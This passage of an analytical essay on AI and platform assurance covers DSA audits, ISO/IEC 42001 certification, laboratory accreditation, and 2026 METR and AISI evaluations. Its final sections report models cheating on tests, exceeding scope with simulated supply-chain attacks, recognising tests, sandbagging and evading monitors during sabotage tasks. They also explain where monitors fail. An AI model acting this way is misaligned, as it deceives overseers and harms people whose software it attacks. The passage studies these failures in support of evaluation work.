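One solution would be to give an opinion only on the specific steps and publish an outside evaluator's measurements separately. Readers would then know that the opinion did not cover the remaining risk.

### The results of the audits

Almost every platform has failed its audit overall. The figures below come from KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the DSA. The counts for 2024 are calculated from its percentages.

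| Reports published | Services | Negative | Positive with comments | Positive | No overall opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports for 2024 instead of 16. The difference probably comes from two services whose auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties but gave no overall opinion. Gjorgjiev and colleagues say that every 2024 report except Wikipedia's included a negative conclusion. In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat received the fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published reports by December 2025.

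The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement. However, these percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and four services were new in 2025, so some of the change may not reflect better compliance.

Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. Albert found that only AliExpress and X, among the original 19 services, had changed auditors, so Wikipedia had kept the same one. Wikipedia's compliance may have deteriorated, or its auditor may have become stricter.

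The auditors found concrete failures. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% in 2024. Auditors also found late responses to complaints, missing categories in transparency reports and figures that did not match the platforms' own data. One platform received a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. Auditors gave no negative conclusions on recommendation systems in 2025, but many platforms still explained too little about how their systems weighted different factors.

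Opinions on the first audits varied. A Commission official said that auditors had "diligently" examined the platforms and that the round was largely a success (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, reviewed all 19 first-round services and found significant problems with how auditors verified transparency practices. Albert adds that the auditors described their methods and evidence too vaguely for outsiders to follow. Another auditor would struggle to check the audit opinion without those details.

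### Auditors who decline to conclude

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusions on some of the risk duties because the Commission was investigating them. The auditors followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms did 17 of the first 19 audits.

The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. According to Albert, auditors also worry that the Commission might later contradict them and expose them to legal claims. He objects that they withdraw where outside scrutiny is most needed. He also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the practice has a sound legal basis.

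Auditors are supposed to withhold a conclusion if they lack sufficient evidence, but an open investigation doesn't establish that they lack it. They can still inspect the platform's records and test its systems. If the mere possibility of unseen evidence prevented a conclusion, the Commission could stop an audit of any duty by opening a case.

Auditors also treat open investigations inconsistently. In 2025, KPMG found that X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though it had no negative conclusion on any single duty. The Commission's rules require at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors, also faced with open investigations, gave no overall opinion.

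Auditors continued to leave out areas under investigation in the third round, in 2026. Scott and Jahangir wrote before all the reports were out and give no full count. KPMG declined to assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties and its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online retailer Shein for similar reasons.

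Some auditors were less hesitant. FTI Consulting found that the pornography site Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row, and rejected its reasons for not introducing site-wide age checks. FTI also concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products were effective enough, though AliExpress rated the risk of fraud as "very low".

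### The audits compared with the Commission's findings

By the third round of audits, the Commission had reached preliminary findings against TikTok and against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first audits of these three services reached no conclusions on the risk duties, so it is hard to say whether the auditors or the Commission noticed a problem first.

TikTok also made binding commitments to the Commission in 2025 on advertising transparency, including a public repository with more detailed data. In another case, TikTok withdrew its "Lite Rewards" programme from the EU. Albert cites this as an example of what can happen when a platform launches a feature without first assessing its risks. The Commission's case concerned a particular product, whereas the auditors who addressed the duty to assess risks before launch at other platforms mostly recommended better policies.

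On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertising repository was inadequate, and it restricted researchers' access to public data.

The Commission was the first to publish a view on these three breaches. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings on all three on 12 July 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting (2024), started work in March and finished on 26 August. FTI may have noticed the problems earlier, but its report came too late to alert the Commission. X cited the audit's conclusions on its advertising repository in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach.

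The Commission also had evidence from outside the audits. It demanded X's internal documents and relied on material from civil society groups, as Alaphilippe notes. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each checkmark application. An auditor who only confirmed that X had a review process would have missed that the reviews were too short for a meaningful identity check.

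The 2025 audits gave little warning of the finding on researchers' access. Auditors gave no platform a negative conclusion on any part of the data access rules that year. They reached no conclusion in 24% of cases on the duty that the Commission fined X for breaching.

The Commission had raised possible violations of the systemic risk rules when it opened its case, but FTI concluded first, in its 2024 audit, that X had failed to comply with parts of Articles 34 and 35. X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but it did not produce that assessment. It also left some borderline posts online while limiting their reach. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought that it should also have considered whether the policy created risks.

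X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with the auditor. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X (2025). BDO gave no conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. The Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its systemic risk duties when it imposed the fine, which covered only the other breaches.

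## Management-system certificates and accredited laboratory tests

Some AI developers pay outsiders to check how they manage risk, though no law like the DSA requires it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. On a later page, Anthropic lists it among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work.

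The certificate covers Anthropic's processes. To find out what a model can do, someone has to test the model. Other industries have an elaborate system for deciding which laboratories to trust with testing.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An organisation that wants a certificate first decides which activities its management system will cover. It then needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and a process for assessing and treating the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on people. It must keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. The standard also lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and incident reporting. The organisation can leave out any it considers unnecessary if it gives its reasons.

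Under the standard, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard contains no test that a model must pass and no limit on a model's capabilities.

The certifier's auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Its original certificate covered only four named services, so customers needed to check whether it included the ones they used.

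Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, applies for a certificate. The auditors pick six of its 30 releases and ask for the risk assessment, test log and sign-off for each. The file for the March release is complete, so the auditors record no problem. They have no duty to repeat the test, and would not see the outside evaluator's result of 61%. The sample can also miss simpler failures. If two of the 30 releases had no test log, a random sample of six would include neither about 63% of the time.

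The resulting certificate lists the organisation, the standard, the activities covered, the certifier and the dates. It doesn't include the auditors' evidence, and it doesn't have to identify any model. Larkfield could release several models over the three years without needing a new certificate for each.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, many of whom doubted that ISO/IEC 42001 was much use. A common complaint was that auditors check whether a process exists but not how good it is. One AI auditor said that both a tiny effort and an enormous one could satisfy some of the criteria, and "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful". Interviewees also thought that two assurance providers in the same industry might interpret the standard differently. The DSA's risk duties raised the same reliability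 problem, but here the auditors' evidence is not public.

The public may also read too much into certificates. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale.

### The chain of accreditation

Schellman, the firm that issued Anthropic's certificate, holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Groves and colleagues explain that certification verifies that a person or thing meets specific criteria, while accreditation recognises that the certifying organisation is qualified. Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work across borders. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals, a single organisation called Global Accreditation Cooperation took over the two main international arrangements for this mutual recognition in January 2026.

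Different standards apply to different kinds of checker:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation's processes |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, on top of 17021-1 | Whether an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products and services | Whether a product meets a specification |
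| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The measured properties of an item |

ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement. IEC (2025), one of the two bodies that publish these standards, says it supports the "competence, consistency and reliability" of certifiers. BSI, which adopted the standard in Britain, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. Better auditors may be less likely to accept a token risk assessment, but 42006 does not add a pass mark to 42001.

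BSI is also a certifier. According to BSI (2026), it was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 first by the Dutch accreditation body, then by the British one, and in March 2026 by the US one. When it announced the British accreditation, BSI (2025) referred to worries about a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI has a commercial interest in that warning, but buyers do need a way to tell qualified certifiers from unqualified ones.

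ANAB accredits Schellman after checking its competence, and Schellman certifies Anthropic after checking its processes. Neither tests the models, which is left to Anthropic's staff or their contractors. If those tests are weak, ANAB and Schellman are unlikely to notice.

### ISO/IEC 17025 and model evaluations

Laboratory accreditation is narrow. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for iBeta, a US company that tests biometric systems, states that accreditation demonstrates "technical competence for a defined scope". A laboratory must meet several technical requirements to be accredited, and model evaluators currently meet some of them better than others.

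Laboratories must use valid methods. They have to show that they can perform a published standard method properly, and they have to validate any method they invent or adapt, for instance by checking that it measures the intended property and gives similar results when repeated. AI evaluators partly meet these requirements. The guides from NIST and the International Network describe many of the right checks, but Brundage and colleagues found that benchmarks still had problems with quality, contamination and whether they measured what they claimed to. They also found that the success of red-teaming depended on the testers' skill.

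The second demand is to evaluate measurement uncertainty, meaning the range of values that the true result could reasonably have. Part of this is easy. If Larkfield's 120 questions are a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the 95% margin of error on a 24% score is:

> 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.076, or about 8 percentage points

But the outside evaluator got 61% from the same model. A laboratory that reported "24%, plus or minus 8 points" would have the statistics right and still mislead its readers. Part of the gap comes from refusals rather than uncertainty, and a proper method would specify whether to remove them. The rest comes from the prompts and the literature search, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to account for every significant source of uncertainty. Evaluators could do so by repeating a test with several levels of elicitation and reporting the spread.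 The remaining error would be hard to quantify and would mostly be underestimation, since someone else might find a better prompt.

Traceability is a bigger problem. A laboratory that weighs something can trace its result through calibrations to the international definition of the kilogram. Capability has no standard unit, but in such cases ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories trace results to certified reference materials or agreed reference procedures. A frozen model with a well-studied score on a secret set of questions could perhaps serve as a reference material. Evaluators would test it regularly, and an unexpected score would indicate that their own setup had changed. They could start doing this now, but there is no agreed reference model yet.

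The last demand is that laboratories compare their results with those of others, where suitable comparisons exist. The usual way is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores their answers. The food safety laboratory described in New Mexico State University's *Commitment to Quality*, for example, takes part in outside proficiency tests for its microbiology. Organisers commonly use a z-score:

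> z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation chosen by the organiser

A z-score above 3 or below −3 normally counts as a failure. Suppose an organiser sends ten evaluators the same model with its refusals removed, and sets the reference value at 60% and the standard deviation at 5 points. A team that gets 61% has a z-score of 0.2, while a team that spends one afternoon on its prompts and gets 40% has a z-score of −4 and fails.

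No standing programme of this kind exists for dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalent is the joint testing exercises in which members of the International Network have run the same tests on the same models. A regular programme would help explain why evaluators' results sometimes disagree and identify teams that consistently underestimate models' capabilities.

A reference value would be hard to set for AI evaluations. The organiser of a food test knows which bacteria it put in the sample, but nobody knows the upper limit of a model's ability. If the organiser of an AI test used the median result as the reference value, ten teams that all missed the same ability would all pass. The organiser would at least know the correct answer if it used models with deliberately hidden abilities.

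### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. To validate a module, a laboratory tests it and a separate body certifies it. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so vendors have a strong reason to get their modules validated.

The vendor hires a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory tests the module, examines its design and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's reviewers question the laboratory about the report and issue the certificate once they are satisfied. The vendor pays the laboratory, but a lenient laboratory still has to convince reviewers who don't depend on the vendor for business. The DSA audits have no second check of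 this kind before publication.

Many of the tests also have known answers. A standard cipher with a given key and message has one correct output, so two laboratories should agree on whether the module produced it.

In recent years, vendors under the scheme have often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory finished its work, and a model could be obsolete by then.

The certificate also covers only a specific version of the module in specific operating environments. If the vendor fixes a security flaw inside the module, the new version is not validated until the laboratory and the programme have processed the change. The programme has a faster route for security fixes, but customers may still have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. AI developers would face this choice often, because they frequently change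 a model's instructions, tools and safeguards after release.

Accredited tests can also miss a hazard for years. Common Criteria, an international scheme, similarly divides the work between laboratories that evaluate security products and national bodies that certify them. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access to certain Infineon security chips could extract a secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluators were skilled and were looking for this general type of weakness. That they still missed it suggests that even a large number of clean results should not be treated as independent evidence when the laboratories use similar methods.

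### Accredited AI testers in 2025 and 2026

Accreditation has reached AI testing, but mostly for ordinary commercial uses. Asia Business Daily reported that a research institute at Dong-Eui University in South Korea added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring machine-learning performance, to the scope of its laboratory accreditation. The specification covers classification, such as sorting images into categories. Testers can check a model's answers against correct labels, so testing classification is much better suited to ISO/IEC 17025 than measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

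Singapore has gone further by accrediting firms that test generative AI. On 14 October 2026 it named the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026)). The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, runs the programme. It checks each firm's claimed testing services against guidelines and reviews its finances, track record and capacity. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific skills.

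According to the page for AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, an accredited firm's assessment covers agreed risks at the time of the test, but not later updates, emergent risks or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software.

In July 2026 CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, launched an accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing (attacking a client's computer systems with permission to find weaknesses). Ten firms hold it, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026). The accreditation shows that a firm uses AI responsibly in its work, not that it can test an AI model. In August, CREST released a separate accreditation for security testing of AI.

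An accredited body may also have a stake in what it examines. In June 2026, ANAB accredited an NVIDIA laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, to inspect the safety of robots and other physical AI systems (ANAB, 2026). ANAB presented the accreditation as progress for independent assurance, but the laboratory's clients build with NVIDIA's own Halos safety platform, so NVIDIA has an interest in their success.

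These schemes were not designed to establish who can measure the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. The accreditor would have to assess auditors' competence, whereas under simple registration a government just lists who may do the work.

### Standard methods and new hazards

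A management-system certificate has the advantage of covering the people who decide what to test, so the certifier's auditors could catch a lapse like Larkfield's late test in September. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to keep reviewing their risks, which may prompt staff to look for a danger that no published test covers. But the certifier has little basis for judging whether they looked hard enough.

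An accredited laboratory offers a result that another laboratory could try to reproduce. But accreditation suits stable, well-described methods, and new hazards may require improvisation. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times that generic benchmarks and jailbreak prompts were a useful start but not enough (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). He thinks testers must tailor their work to each application, its tools and the threats it faces.

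Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard would make results more reproducible and comparable. That would help with accreditation, but developers could train their models on a standard test, deliberately or not. The standard would work better if it specified how to build, run and report a test while leaving the questions secret and replaceable. Accreditation bodies already grant some laboratories a "flexible scope", which lets them adapt their methods within an approved field without a new assessment each time.

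The two templates could also support each other. Larkfield's certifier now checks whether the company has a testing procedure and follows it. If the criteria also required a competent laboratory to test each major model with its refusals removed, the certifier could confirm that the tests were done without running them itself.

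## The 2026 capability evaluations by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Even if Larkfield's certifier confirmed that a competent laboratory had tested every model, customers would still need to know what the tests could show. Two of the best-known outside testers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Both published results in 2026 on the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

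### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI had long used short hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time. Real attacks take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built a cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack. In this range, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole company network. AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours.

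AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur about one time in 40 if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

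In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The interval for this result is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version was probably better, but the tests don't show by how much.

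OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A difference of one attempt is too small to justify ranking it below the first version of Mythos Preview.

The small sample matters less for judging whether a model can complete the attack at all, because one genuine success shows that it can. But the range had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

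### Why a failure proves less than a success

A low score can reflect refusals or weak elicitation, as in Larkfield's case, or an obstacle largely unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before the industrial part.

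The token limit greatly affects the results. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. In a later post, AISI reported that higher limits change both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A developer that promises to test "with adequate resources" could therefore pass or fail its own threshold depending on the token limit it chooses. An attacker with more money could also run the model beyond the evaluator's limit.

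AISI also overestimated how long its hardest range would go unsolved. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. By the same method as before, 12 out of 12 shows only that the success rate is above about 74%, but that is far more informative than 3 out of 10.

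An error in the setup of Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. Their success therefore shows what they can do from inside a network, but gives little evidence of whether they could have broken in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. On the other hand, better tools, a bigger budget or human help might have improved the models' results.

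Contamination is another possible problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

A capability score is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do. An evaluator who reports a success has to rule out shortcuts and leaked answers, which is hard but feasible. To prove that a model lacks a capability, they would have to rule out every better prompt or tool and every larger budget that somebody else might try.

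### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon does not mean the model runs for ten hours.

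For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results, which one can write as:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, that chance is one half.

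When a model succeeds at nearly every task, a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate greatly. If b is taken to be 1 for simplicity, a model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 9 hours. At 95% the horizon is 19 hours, and at 99% it is 99 hours.

This became a serious problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

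| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

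METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Because METR's usual rule was clear and another practitioner could repeat the calculation, an auditor could have certified that METR followed the rule and got 11.3 hours, but not that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Under the IAASB's tests, the rule would be a reliable but incomplete criterion, since it leaves out whether the model could have done the work without cheating.

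METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own test did little to support it, and some of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI.

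OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that OpenAI checked only for confidential information and that the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The method had worked better on an earlier model. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Even the top of that range was shorter than a working day, so the conclusion depended less on the exact figure.

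In November, METR replaced part of its old measure. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. They did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

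### How evaluators look for cheating

More than one evaluator has found models cheating. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

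AISI used another language model to search the records of each run for forbidden actions. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. The reported rates are still minimums.

Simpler checks worked badly. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also didn't reliably mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

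AISI also has people read the records behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge cheating has not inflated those results. A second evaluator could repeat that check if AISI shared the records. Such checks are a practical way to make capability results easier to verify, but they take time, and AISI worries that fast releases will leave too little time for them.

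### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, when the attack was outside the scope of its assignment. The test ran entirely in simulation, before the model's public release and with its cyber filters switched off. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

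Unclear instructions may explain part of the result. When AISI rewrote them to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. But people may give models equally unclear assignments, so the first version of the test is also relevant to ordinary use.

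OpenAI's own test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the opposite ranking. It measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI therefore called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows people's intentions.

Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks. Astra may have learned to respect the kind of limit that OpenAI tested but not the kind that AISI tested. Ability could also explain some of the difference, because a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, since AISI also found more unauthorised attack activity overall from Astra.

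A claim that a model "stays within its authorised scope" is therefore too vague to audit. An audit criterion would have to specify the tasks, the instructions and the safeguards in place. Whoever chose these conditions could largely decide whether Astra or Sol looked safer.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose Larkfield gives a new model 300 tasks in a simulated office, and the model never goes beyond its instructions. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 1%.

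Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

> upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a popular product. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the result is consistent with up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, Larkfield would need about three million clean runs.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. Running one task 300 times gives little evidence about other tasks. A customer who is trying to make the model misbehave will look for its weak points, so testing on random tasks understates the risk from such customers.

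The calculation fails in a different way if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 tasks as tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 30 runs then provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Larkfield would not know which 30 they were, or even that the number was so low. If the model recognised every test, 300 clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

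OpenAI tried to make one test resemble real use by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor raised 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. That estimate is much more precise than a few hundred runs could give, and the difference between the models is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But at that rate, ten million tasks would still produce about 6,300 flags, and the count includes only behavior the monitor caught. Socket adds that the result doesn't establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment.

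### Models that recognise a test

Models have become good at identifying the environment they are running in. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The test examined what an agent could learn about its surroundings and doesn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result.

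METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of Astra's simulated attacks. A model could attack more freely than it would on the internet if it believes nothing around it is real, or hold back if it suspects that evaluators are watching.

OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

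The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on a current frontier model. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra also had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

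These tests show that Astra can underperform undetected when told to, but not that it does so on its own. They still make low scores weaker evidence of low capability, because an evaluator relying on the same monitors would be unlikely to notice if Astra underperformed deliberately. OpenAI also counts how often a model reasons about its grading or monitoring, but it can count only the reasoning that the model writes down. A drop in the count could therefore mean that the model thinks about tests less often, or only that it writes about them less often.

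In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The comparison used an auditing game, in which the organisers already know the models' hidden abilities, so real cases may be harder to catch.

Because Sol's cheating was obvious and OpenAI had reported other incidents, METR thought that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released ten weeks after Sol, had about half as many serious flags and revealed less in its reasoning. The drop in flags could reflect better alignment or a greater ability to avoid detection, and the published results cannot separate the two explanations. METR thinks that separating them would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in ordinary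 tests before release.

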